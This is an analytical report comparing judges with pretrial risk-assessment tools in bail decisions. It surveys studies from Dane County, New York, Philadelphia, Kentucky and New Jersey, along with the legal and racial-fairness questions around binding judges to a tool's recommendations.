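The claim that most judges did worse than random depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if everyone were released. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved, which is 13.2 per 100 defendants. The estimate therefore implies that only 1.5 of the 17 jailed would have misbehaved, or about 9%, compared with 16% of those released.

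The judges may have done worse than random release at the same rate, but that would mean that as a group they tended to jail the safer people. The estimate of 14.7% has a standard error of 1.0 point, and if the true figure were 16%, the judges would do about as well as random release. The comparison is therefore less certain than the headline result suggests.

The comparison with the tool is more reliable. The published averages imply that about 14% of the people released in line with a recommendation misbehaved. For the tool's overall rate to match the judges' 15.9%, about 27% of the people jailed against a recommendation of release would have had to misbehave if released, roughly twice the rate among those who were. Judges would have needed considerable skill to identify such a group, and their results elsewhere don't suggest that they had it.

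Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best or worst about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. But both versions rest on the assumption that the pattern across judges is due to their release rates, so neither fully deals with the possibility that lenient judges are better at choosing whom to release.

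### What the better judges did differently

Judges' skill seems fairly stable. A judge who did 1 percentage point worse than the tool in the first half of her cases could be expected to do about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably which ones a court should leave free to depart from the tool's recommendations.

To look for patterns, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. They used a generous threshold, placing a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the tool. Misconduct averaged 1.5 points below the tool's in the better group and 3.5 points above it in the worse group.

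Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores, and for people with similar records. They differed more in how they used information left out of the tool. Judges in the worse group were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose files contained warnings from pretrial staff, even though these warnings predicted misconduct.

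Angelova and colleagues also found that judges in the worse group overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case carried little information about other defendants. Yet over the next four shifts, the worse group's release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better group's hardly changed.

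Experience, sex, race and political affiliation did not predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but former prosecutors were not significantly different from other judges. In January 2026, Davis Vanguard reported on a newer study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, in which Oded Oren and Chad Topaz found that judges with law enforcement backgrounds were 3.9% more likely to order detention. Their category combines police officers and prosecutors, and the results as reported do not show whether these judges were less accurate.

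The better judges also attached different conditions to release. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions, while the worse group relied more on cash bail. If those conditions prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set rather than from choosing whom to release. That would violate the assumption that judges affect outcomes only through the release decision. A court could then require judges to follow the algorithm on whom to release and still keep some of this advantage by letting them set the conditions.

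### Why did the tool look worse in Dane County?

The judge-assignment studies seem to contradict the Dane County results, which counted against a binding rule at moderate and high cost ratios. But they differ from the trial in several ways at once:

| | New York City (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Dane County (Ben-Michael and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
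| Tool | Trained model | Local points table | PSA and county table |
| Decision compared | Release or jail | Release or jail | Release without cash bail, or cash bail |
| Yardstick | Misconduct at an equal release rate | Misconduct at an equal release rate | Both kinds of mistake at the tool's own cut-off |
| Missing outcomes | Filled in from similar people, checked with lenient judges | Line through the results of 62 judges | Highest and lowest possible values |
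| Judges | Many | 62 | Mostly one commissioner |

The type of tool explains little, at least in the one place where researchers tested it. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points table with a trained model of the kind used in New York, misconduct fell by a further 0.4 percentage points and the share of judges who did worse than the tool rose from 90% to 95%. The simple table therefore already had most of the model's advantage over judges. But the table was fitted to local defendants and the PSA was not, so the PSA's scores may predict less well in Dane County.

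The basis of comparison matters much more. A comparison at an equal release rate tests only the scores, however the two kinds of error are weighted, while a comparison at the tool's own cut-off also counts a badly chosen cut-off against the tool.

In the mid-Atlantic city, switching to the trial's yardstick would hardly change the verdict, because the tool would jail 16% of people and the judges jailed 17%. These rough figures per 100 defendants use the extrapolated rates at face value:

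| System | Jailed | False negatives | False positives | All mistakes (ℓ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with tool | 17 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| Tool alone | 16 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 24.5 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 14.7 | 0 | 14.7 |

Here a false positive means jailing someone who would not have misbehaved. The tool makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the judges, so it is better at every value of ℓ. But releasing everyone is better than the tool if ℓ is above about 0.24. Angelova and colleagues observe that releasing everyone would even give a lower misconduct rate among released people than the judges had. The number of people who misbehave would still rise, from 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants.

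The recommendations in Dane County's table were much harsher than the commissioner's decisions, which counted heavily against the tool on the trial's measure. Nobody has published a comparison at equal rates, which would test the tool's scores on their own.

Assumptions about missing outcomes also contribute, but mainly at low cost ratios. If Angelova and colleagues had ignored the random assignment of judges and allowed for the best and worst cases, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. Their firm result therefore comes from the differences in judges' release rates and the line drawn through them. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider that study the closest to their own, but stress that the design of their trial guarantees conditions that judge-assignment studies have to assume.

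In Dane County, assumptions more favourable to the tool could change the answer only when ℓ is below 0.6. The tool would do better than the commissioner at the lower of these ratios if the people he detained despite a recommendation to release them were as safe as the extrapolation suggests for similar people in the mid-Atlantic city.

Differences in what counts as release probably don't explain why the city's tool looked better. About 37% of the people released in the city had been given cash bail at the first hearing. If the study had counted those orders as the trial did, the judges would have had about 31 more cash bail orders per 100 defendants. The tool never recommended cash bail, so this would probably make the judges look even worse, though nobody has rerun the study that way.

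The hearing could matter because it determines what information a judge has that the tool lacks. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing began. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders added little. Dane County's commissioner heard from lawyers on both sides. Utah's judges also decided from files, and they departed from the recommendation far more often than the commissioner did. But New York's judges had courtroom hearings too, so hearings alone can't explain the pattern, and no study has varied the hearings while keeping the judges and the tool the same.

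The commissioner may also have been better than most judges. If Dane County resembled the mid-Atlantic city, roughly one judge in ten would do better than the tool, and a trial with one main decision-maker might happen to study such a judge. To learn how much judges differ, a court with many judges could randomly assign both the judge and whether the judge sees the printout. This would show how much the printout helps each group of judges and reveal some of the outcomes that remain unknown when strict judges detain defendants.

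## What happened where laws or guidelines told judges to start from the recommendation?

Judges mostly kept to their earlier habits. In Philadelphia, judges given bail guidelines followed them in about three-quarters of cases, but released about the same share of defendants as colleagues without guidelines. In Kentucky, a law told judges to release lower-risk defendants without cash bail, and release rates rose about a ninth as much as they would have if judges had fully complied. A later Kentucky programme released some people before any judge saw their case, which cut their time in jail by almost half.

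### Philadelphia's bail guidelines

Philadelphia's Municipal Court tested its bail guidelines in a randomised experiment from January 1981 to March 1982. The criminologists John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson built the guidelines with a committee of the court's judges, and describe the work in the National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (1984). They had first studied 4,800 bail decisions and found large differences between judges. The judges disliked the idea of a limit on their discretion, but accepted some guidance because of this finding.

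The guidelines were a grid with 15 levels of charge seriousness down the side and 5 risk groups across the top. Each of the 75 boxes gave a suggested decision. The grid suggested release without cash bail for the least serious charges, whatever the risk, and bail of $3,000 to $10,000 for the most serious charge at the highest risk. Many of the boxes in between allowed anything from release to a small amount of cash bail.

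The committee filled in the grid's boxes by starting from the bail that judges had set for similar defendants, then adjusting the figures based on how often those defendants had missed court, been arrested again or stayed in jail. The grid was therefore partly a more consistent version of what judges already did. Judges could depart from it in any individual case, and were asked to tick or write a reason on the form when they did.

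Eight judges were randomly assigned to use the grid, and eight to carry on as before. The researchers collected 20 cases from each judge in each of six charge categories, or 120 cases per judge and 1,920 in total. Because of these quotas, the release rates are for an even mix of charges, not the city's usual caseload.

### Why Philadelphia randomised judges

Goldkamp and Gottfredson assigned the grid to judges rather than to individual cases because a judge who had used it in one case would remember it in the next. Hanson's account raised the same problem in Dane County. Under their design, the judges in the comparison group never used the grid. The experiment could also show how judges act when they have guidelines every day, and whether different judges treat similar defendants alike.

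As in any trial that assigns whole judges, having so few limits the precision of the results. One of the eight guideline judges misunderstood the procedure, deciding each case in his own way and only then checking whether he had departed from the grid. Goldkamp and Gottfredson left him out of most of the analysis, which leaves seven guideline judges and 840 cases. Removing a judge after random assignment can bias the comparison, although they report that including him made no marked difference.

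His mistake gives some indication of how often a judge would agree with the grid without consulting it. His decisions fell within the suggested range in 59% of cases, compared with 76% for the other seven judges. But two of those seven had rates of 64% and 67%, so he may simply have disagreed with the grid more than most judges.

### How often the judges departed

The seven judges departed from the grid in about 24% of cases, but the rate depended heavily on what it suggested:

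| Suggested decision | Cases | Judge departed |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 302 | 16% |
| Anything from release to low cash bail | 126 | 8% |
| Cash bail | 412 | 35% |

The 8% in the middle row is weak evidence of whether judges accepted the guidance, because few orders could fall outside a range that includes both release and cash bail. In the first two rows, every departure must have been towards a harsher order, since release was already allowed. Judges made 114 departures towards harsher orders and 90 towards more lenient ones, so all 90 lenient departures came from cases where the grid suggested cash bail. When judges departed from the grid in those cases, they were more often lenient than harsh.

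Philadelphia's judges ordered cash bail against a suggestion of release in 16% of cases. Dane County's commissioner did so in 11% of cases when he had the printout, and Utah's judges did so in 72%. A likely reason for the gap is how far the guidance was from existing practice. Philadelphia's grid was developed from its judges' own decisions, while Utah's tool recommended release for most defendants in courts that were used to setting bail for four out of five. Differences in legal power can't explain the gap, because all of these judges were free to depart from the recommendations.

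Philadelphia judges also varied in how often they departed, from 9% of cases to 36%. Overall, they gave no reason for 35% of their departures, and one judge gave none for 65%. The most common reasons were the defendant's criminal record, history of court appearances and current charge, all of which the grid already took into account.

Some judges may not have understood how the grid worked. Others may have thought it gave these facts too little weight. For instance, it treated a defendant with 20 missed court dates the same as one with 3. Either way, requiring reasons didn't ensure that judges departed only because of something the guidelines had left out, the usual justification for allowing overrides.

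### What the guidelines changed

The guideline judges released 44.3% of defendants without requiring cash, and the other judges released 43.9%. Goldkamp and Gottfredson had expected little difference, because they designed the grid to make decisions more consistent rather than more lenient.

In the published figures for each judge, release rates ranged from 36% to 61% among the guideline judges and from 28% to 62% among the others. With that much variation, the guidelines could have raised or lowered the average release rate by about 11 percentage points without the experiment detecting it. The range is a little narrower among the guideline judges, but with seven judges in one group and eight in the other, chance could easily have produced that difference.

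Release rates are a crude test of consistency, since two judges can release the same share of defendants while choosing different ones. The report also compares the bail that judges set for defendants in the same box of the grid. Joseph Glancey, the court's president judge, wrote in its foreword that the guidelines had made bail more consistent and more equitable while keeping misconduct by released defendants under control. Glancey had championed the project, so his praise is somewhat weaker evidence, but the court did adopt the guidelines for all its judges in the spring of 1982.

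The criminologist Don Gottfredson argues in a preface that the experiment proves voluntary guidelines can achieve the compliance their designers seek. This grid did achieve it, with 76% agreement, but judges would have stayed within many of its ranges anyway, so the guidelines may have changed only a small share of decisions. A county that wants its judges to decide quite differently can't expect the same compliance from the same kind of form.

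### Kentucky's presumption of release

Kentucky has used risk scores before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides How Algorithms and Humans Interact in Judges' Decisions About Bail*. Until June 2011, judges could look at the score but got no recommendation based on it. A law known as House Bill 463 then required them to consider the score and directed them to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail.

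Under the statute, the court "shall" release a defendant who poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is not likely to be a danger to others. For moderate-risk defendants, the judge should consider conditions such as electronic monitoring. The judge still decides whether a particular defendant poses a low risk, with the score as one of the things to consider. A judge who thinks that a low-scoring defendant is dangerous can therefore order cash bail without breaking the law.

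Many judges did order it. According to calculations in a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendation in every case, but it rose by 4.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) follows Kentucky's courts before and after the law. Judges' bail orders changed markedly at first, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and new arrests before trial increased.

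A before-and-after comparison like this measures the combined effect of everything that changed around June 2011. The law changed several things at once, and the mix of people the police arrested was changing too. If officers stop booking people for petty offences, for example, the remaining defendants will be a riskier group, and the misconduct rate can rise even if judges decide as before. Stevenson's results are therefore better evidence about the effect of the whole reform than about the effect of the recommendation alone.

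Even so, the Kentucky results are a reason for caution about the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York City. Those gains depended on releasing people strictly in order of predicted risk. Kentucky's judges chose which recommendations to follow, so the state could not count on similar gains.

### Did the recommendation itself matter?

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of the recommendation from the effects of the rest of the reform. The method of calculating the scores stayed the same between 2011 and 2013, but low-risk and moderate-risk defendants began to receive a recommendation of release without cash bail. High-risk defendants did not, so they can serve as a comparison group.

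Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges released 30 of every 100 lower-risk defendants without cash bail before the law and 48 after it, while the number for high-risk defendants rose from 15 to 18. If the 3 extra high-risk releases reflect a trend that affected both groups equally, the law accounts for 15 of the 18 extra lower-risk releases. That is a 50% increase on the original 30, the same percentage increase that Albright found.

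A second comparison is limited to defendants with scores close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Defendants on opposite sides of it had almost the same score but got different recommendations after June 2011, but not before. Among the moderate-risk defendants in this group, orders without cash bail rose by about 40%.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to look at the scores. Some judges may have released more people because they had never read the scores before. To estimate how often judges already used them, Albright examined decisions around the boundary between low and moderate risk. Crossing it changes the label on the file but not the recommendation, so any jump in judges' decisions there must come from the label. Comparing this jump before and after the law suggests that judges were already using the risk levels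 in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they were not, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased orders without cash bail by 30% to 40% for people near the cut-off.

Albright also looked at defendants who were charged with misdemeanours and had no risk factors, such as missed court dates or past convictions. Orders without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too, although judges hardly need a score to see that such defendants are low risk.

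A recommendation that only conveyed information should have had no effect on judges who already knew the score. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point out that they followed it if someone they released commits a crime. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that some judges complied because the legislature had told them to. Which explanation is right matters to a county that issues its own recommendations, since a local table has less authority than a state law and may offer less protection from blame.

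Both comparisons also assume that no other change at the time affected high-risk defendants differently from other defendants. If the lack of a recommendation made judges harsher with high-risk defendants, the gap between the groups would grow and the estimate would be too high.

Albright cites two other studies in which recommendations seem to have affected decisions. One found that release rates at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that detains people for deportation, fell by half after its software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the recommendations alone. The other found that when a clerk's arithmetic error made the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines too high or too low, the actual sentence tended to move in the same direction. This is good evidence that judges respond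 to a recommended number even when it is wrong.

### Why more lenient orders meant few extra releases

Lenient orders rose by 50% while releases rose by only 4 percentage points, partly because the two figures measure different things. Albright counts what judges ordered, while the other figure measures how many people got out of jail. Suppose judges drop cash bail for 15 more people in every 100. If 11 of them would have paid the bail anyway, only 4 more people go free. The other 11 benefit by keeping their money, but the jail population barely falls.

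Timing also matters, because Albright's data end in 2013 and the effects that Stevenson found were weakening over time. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that nearly 60% of the state's cases were subject to money bail around 2018, seven years after the law. In Washington, D.C., about 5% of defendants were released on money bail. Kentucky judges' use of money bail also varied by county. Albright finds that the judges departed from the release recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

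A bail system can be at legal risk when judges often depart from recommendations. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge examined how local judges did so, as *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, describes. The court of appeals upheld the order against the county because its bail decisions were arbitrary in practice and so violated the constitutional right to due process. *Judging Risk* notes that how judges use a tool has therefore become a constitutional question as well as a practical one.

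### Releasing people without a judge

Kentucky has also tried something much closer to a binding rule. Under its automatic release programme, people arrested for low-level offences go free without bail, and no judge makes the decision. The programme covers only those offences, and it can require release but not detention.

Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

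For every 100 people arrested, there were 3.3 more missed court dates, and jail time fell by as much as 43 people would previously have served on average. That is about 13 people's average jail time saved for each extra missed date. Baughman puts the cost of a day in jail at $331 and the cost of a missed court date at up to $518. As a rough estimate, the savings on jail therefore exceeded the cost of the extra missed dates if people had previously spent an average of more than about 3 hours in jail.

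That calculation leaves out new crime. If the rise of 0.7 points in new arrests was real, and each one involved a theft at the top of Baughman's price range, the average stay would need to have been longer than about 7 hours for the programme to be worthwhile. The result would be quite different for serious violence, but the programme covers only low-level cases. The trade-off may differ for people whom Kentucky still sends to a judge.

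The programme contrasts sharply with the 2011 law, although the two policies covered different people. The 2011 law told judges to start from release and let them decide when to depart from it, while the programme took effect before a judge could decide. Part of the saving probably came from speed, since nobody had to wait in jail for a decision, and even a judge who followed every recommendation would have taken some time.

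### What the law requires of judges who depart

New Jersey puts more pressure on its judges than Kentucky does. Its Criminal Justice Reform Act has applied since January 2017, and its courts use the PSA. A judge who sets release terms that go against the recommendation must explain why in the release order. Judges may set cash bail only if no other condition would reasonably ensure that the defendant returns to court.

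The second rule may matter more than the first because, as Philadelphia showed, a judge can easily leave out a reason or repeat one that the tool has already counted. But a New Jersey judge who distrusts a low score can't simply set $500 bail, as a judge in Kentucky could. To keep someone in jail, the prosecutor generally has to ask for a detention hearing and present clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would be enough.

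Under New Jersey's court rules, a recommendation against release can count as evidence at that hearing. The state's Supreme Court limited this in *State v. Mercedes* (2018), holding that a recommendation based only on the type of charge can't by itself justify detention, except for the most serious charges, where the statute presumes detention.

New Jersey combined a recommendation with strict limits on the alternatives, and it had about 44% fewer people in jail awaiting trial at the end of 2018 than at the end of 2015, according to the state judiciary. This drop does not measure the effect of the PSA, because the act changed the rules on cash bail, detention and trial deadlines at the same time, and the number had started to fall before the act took effect.

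Other states restrict how much weight judges can give a score. Illinois, which abolished cash bail in September 2023, forbids courts to use a risk tool as the sole basis for denying release. Defence lawyers there have the right to see how the tool works and to challenge its validity. Texas goes further by barring risk scores and recommended bail amounts from the report on each defendant's record that judges receive before setting bail.

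The Illinois rule prevents courts from jailing someone because of a score alone, but not from releasing someone for that reason. Requiring judges to follow Dane County's table in full would be hard to reconcile with the principle behind the Illinois rule, because the table would then impose cash bail automatically. A rule that only required release would not face that objection.

The best-known court ruling on risk scores concerns sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the appeal of a man whose sentencing judge had seen his results from COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and reports that contain the score must warn them about its weaknesses, including doubts about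 its accuracy for minority offenders.

*Loomis* does not directly govern bail, and its concern about secret scoring applies less to the PSA, whose scoring method is public. But the court allowed COMPAS partly because the judge still made an individual decision, which a binding rule would eliminate. Wisconsin's courts might accept a binding rule for release, since the defendant would have little reason to complain. But a defendant jailed because they couldn't pay the bail required under the table could use the court's reasoning to make a strong case against the rule.

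### Pressure on courts in 2025

Recent politics has made it riskier for a county to bind its judges to release people. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to list states and localities that had largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and told federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from those places. The order addresses cash bail policies rather than risk tools, but a county could draw attention if it bound its judges to a tool that recommends release without cash bail for most defendants.

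In November 2025, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that binds judges in the opposite direction. Judges must now deny bail to people accused of certain serious felonies if prosecutors prove that no bail would be enough to secure their return to court or protect the public. The rule depends on the charge and the prosecution's evidence, and does not require a risk score. Like Kentucky's 2011 law, it leaves the judge to decide whether its condition has been met.

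## Would a binding rule be fair to defendants?

A binding rule would give defendants with the same record the same order, which judges often fail to do. That would not be enough to make the orders fair, because criminal records partly reflect where police make arrests. Dane County's table would also have led to significantly more needless bail orders for non-white defendants than the commissioner made. The objection that a rule denies people an individual decision is strong when the rule imposes cash bail but weak when it only grants release.

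### Results by race and sex

Race and sex are not inputs to the PSA, so under a binding rule neither could affect an order directly. The rule could still affect groups differently if their records differ.

In the Dane County data on new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have produced significantly more false positives than the judge alone among non-white defendants and among men. The overall result was ambiguous for white defendants and for women. When they compared the tool with the judge who saw the printout, the result was ambiguous for white defendants and for men. Non-white defendants are therefore the only group for whom the judge clearly did better in both comparisons, at least when needless bail is given enough weight.

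This is a reason for concern about the table, but it doesn't prove that the table was harsher on non-white defendants than on white ones. The article reports no direct test of the difference between the groups, and one group can show a statistically significant result and the other an ambiguous one even if the true effects are similar.

The counts published by Imai and colleagues show how often the judge ordered cash bail for each group:

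| | Defendants | Judge alone | Judge with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 734 | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White men | 757 | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white women | 154 | 21.0% | 8.2% |
| White women | 246 | 20.9% | 20.6% |

The printout seems to have led to milder orders for women, but nearly all of the change was among non-white women, for whom cash bail fell from 17 of 81 cases to 6 of 73. This could still be chance, because there were so few orders and a gap might have appeared in any of four groups.

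### Defendants who would behave alike

These percentages can't show whether the differences are unfair, because the groups may differ in how many people would miss court or be arrested again. Imai and colleagues therefore use a standard called principal fairness, under which race and sex should not affect which order a judge gives to defendants who would respond to each possible order in the same way. For example, if 30% of men who would neither miss court nor be arrested again under any order got cash bail, and 20% of such women did, the gap would be 10 percentage points. A printout that widened the gap to 15 points would make the decisions less fair by this standard.

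Even without the printout, the judge seemed more likely to order cash bail for men than for women of the same type. The printout appeared to widen that gap, but the increase was statistically significant only when the researchers grouped defendants by violent arrests, and only among those who would be arrested under at least some orders. The researchers found no significant change in any racial gap, which they tested among men only because the sample had too few women. A racial gap may still have existed without the printout.

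The finding about women is fragile because it depends on estimates of what each defendant would have done under orders the judge never gave, and only a handful of women were arrested for a new violent crime. It also assumes that cash bail never makes misconduct more likely, which the researchers no longer assumed in their later work on Utah.

A wider gap doesn't always mean worse decisions either. The printout may have helped the judge tell riskier male defendants from safer ones, while it seemed to make the orders for women milder whatever their risk.

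A judge who is only given a printout can still be more lenient with women than with men who have the same record, but a binding rule would prevent this. If women misbehave less often than men with the same score, a rule that treats equal scores equally would be too harsh on women. It would then fail the test of principal fairness because it did not take sex into account.

### A biased judge or a biased tool?

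If a tool is biased, leaving the decision to a judge makes things fairer only if the judge is less biased. A fair comparison therefore applies the same test to both. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, supply such a test. They compare how often judges release white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An invented judge shows how it works:

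| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released, of those who would cause no trouble | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Released, of those who would misbehave | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Released, of all defendants | 84 of 100 | 71 of 100 |

The overall gap is 13 percentage points. Among people who would behave alike, it is 10 points, and the other 3 reflect the difference in risk between the groups. Arnold and colleagues estimate each group's total risk by extrapolating from lenient judges, as in the mid-Atlantic study, but separately for each race.

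In New York City, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate is that 4.2 of those points, or 62%, remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About 87% of the judges discriminated against Black defendants in this sense, and stricter judges tended to discriminate more.

The measure includes disparities that don't come from prejudice. A judge who gives great weight to past convictions, for example, might treat Black defendants worse without considering race. But comparing defendants with similar criminal histories and charges reduced the 4.2-point gap by only 0.7 points. Most of the gap was therefore between defendants with similar records, and a binding rule based on those records would remove that part.

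The rule could also create a new gap by giving records more weight than judges do. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), a companion paper by the same three economists, tested this by applying their method to a model trained on New York cases. Although the model did not use race as an input, it would have released white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That is nearly twice the gap they found for the judges. A tool that leaves out race can therefore be less equal than the judges it replaces, though the PSA would not necessarily do the same in another county.

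The size of the gap depends on the tool's design. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that their simulated policy for the same city could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. The gap also depends on the cut-off, because a table that requires cash bail for 5% of defendants leaves much less room for a racial gap than one that requires it for 36%, as Dane County's did.

Courts could also reduce discrimination by judges without a binding rule. Arnold and colleagues simulated release quotas for each race, based on their estimates for each judge. In the simulation, quotas for the most discriminatory judges cut the average level of discrimination by 36%, and quotas for all judges nearly eliminated it. But explicit racial quotas would face serious legal objections that a table of points would not.

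### The same score before different judges

Advice can leave racial gaps in place even when everyone with the same score gets the same recommendation. According to the 2024 version of Albright's study, Kentucky's judges departed from release recommendations more often for Black defendants, so the recommendations widened the racial gap among people with the same score.

The main reason was that judges who served areas with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendations. Suppose one judge follows 80% of recommendations to release and hears 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants. Another follows 40% and hears 50 of each. Neither judge treats the races differently, but between them, 66% of the white defendants and 47% of the Black defendants get the recommended release.

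Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to give them less political protection. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, and the 2025 revision no longer lists the racial gap among its main results. Still, a statewide rule requiring every judge to grant release would remove this kind of gap whatever its cause, while training or supervising each judge to treat the races alike would not.

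### When arrest records reflect policing

Critics interviewed by Government Technology object to any attempt to build a race-neutral tool "within an unequal system of justice". If the police arrest Black people more often than white people for similar conduct, Black defendants will have longer records and higher scores. They will also have more new arrests after release, so the tool's predictions will seem accurate.

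The best-known dispute over such scores began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

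Both claims can be true. In this invented example, a "high risk" label means the same chance of a new arrest in two groups of 100 defendants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a new arrest | 40 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Labelled high risk and would have a new arrest | 30 (60% of those labelled) | 15 (60% of those labelled) |
| Labelled high risk, of those with no new arrest | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

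The label catches three-quarters of future arrests in both groups, but people in group A who aren't arrested again are much more likely to get it. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, among others, later proved that when the groups' rates of new arrest differ, an imperfect label can't imply the same chance of arrest in each group and also have the same rates of both kinds of error. A county therefore has to choose which kind of equality it wants, whether a judge or a table makes the decisions.

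Biased policing can make the difference in arrest rates misleading. Suppose 50 people in each group commit a new offence, but the police arrest 40 of those in group A and only 20 in group B. The groups are equally dangerous, yet the tool labels twice as many people in group A as high risk. Checking the tool against new arrests would not reveal the problem, because the same bias affects both the scores and the arrests.

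This weakness affects the evidence on judges too. The Dane County and Utah trials both counted new arrests or citations, so a judge or a tool would get credit for a correct bail order even if the police arrested the defendant only because they watched his neighbourhood closely. Arnold and colleagues take existing differences in misconduct risk as given, and acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could be one cause. Their estimate covers only the discrimination that judges add, so the remaining third of the racial gap in release rates could still reflect discrimination at an earlier stage.

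Missed court dates are probably a safer basis for a rule because the court records them itself, but they are not free of the problem, since Dane County counted only those for which the court issued a warrant. Binding judges to the table would also prevent them from making allowances for a record made longer by heavy policing, though the New York results give little reason to expect that most judges would make such allowances if they were free to.

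### Facts outside the table

A defendant might accept that the table treats everyone alike but object that it leaves out his circumstances. In Dane County, the law required the commissioner to consider ties to the community, such as a job or family nearby, which do not affect the PSA score. Imai and colleagues also found that the table's recommendation was only mildly informative about which defendants should get cash bail, so considering other facts could improve the decision.

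The effect of facts the score leaves out, such as whether a defendant has a job, depends on how the judge uses them and how close the case is. In an invented example, 120 defendants have the same score, and 42 of them (35%) would miss court. At ℓ = 0.5, the break-even chance is 33%, so the table recommends cash bail for all of them. Forty have jobs, and only 10 of those (25%) would miss court.

| Orders for the 120 defendants | False negatives | False positives | Loss at ℓ = 0.5 |
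|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail for everyone | 0 | 78 | 39 |
| Release for the 40 with jobs | 10 | 48 | 34 |
| Release for 40 people picked at random | 14 | 52 | 40 |

A judge who correctly uses the information about jobs reduces the loss by 5, while a judge who is swayed by which lawyer speaks well, and so effectively decides at random, increases it by only 1. Discretion is worth the risk here because the case is close.

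Judges have little reason to order cash bail when defendants are clearly likely to appear in court. If only 12 of the 120 defendants would miss court, releasing everyone gives a loss of 12. A judge who orders cash bail for 40 of them at random raises the loss to 26. She would need very good information to justify choosing bail, but the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic study relied on facts that predicted little, such as a missing telephone number.

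Some people think a defendant has a right to an individual decision even if it is less accurate. A common reply is that judges generalise too. A judge who releases someone because he has a job is relying on how other people with jobs behave, just as the table is based on how other people with missed court dates behave. Knowing more facts about the defendant makes the comparison group smaller, but the judge is still predicting what he will do from how other people behave.

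That reply is weaker when a defendant disputes what his record means. If he missed court because he was in hospital, the missed date is weak evidence about whether he will come back, and it is no evidence at all if it belongs to another person with the same name. The right to explain such things before being jailed seems worth protecting even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate, because it treats the defendant as someone who can answer the case against him. A right to have the order depend on the judge's general impression is harder to defend, because the resulting mistakes would keep other defendants in jail needlessly.

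But keeping the judge's discretion does not guarantee anyone a chance to speak. Utah's judges held no hearing, and defendants in Dane County usually stayed silent at theirs. A one-way rule that requires release also takes little from defendants, who have no need to argue against an order in their favour. Victims would have the most reason to object, because the judge could no longer consider their fears.

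### Who answers for a mistake?

The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* reports that supporters of risk tools argue mathematical rules make decisions more transparent and accountable. Critics worry that nobody will take responsibility for a decision if the judge can blame the rule.

In Albright's model of bail decisions, the public blames a judge when someone she released commits a crime, but can't blame her for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released. A judge who isn't bound by a rule therefore has a reason to be too harsh.

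Recommendations shift some of that blame away from judges. Albright cites judges in New York City who said they released people only "because the law forced them to". By contrast, after someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime in Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A rule that requires release would protect judges from this pressure, but under a rule that requires cash bail, a defendant could be jailed without any official having decided that his case called for cash bail.

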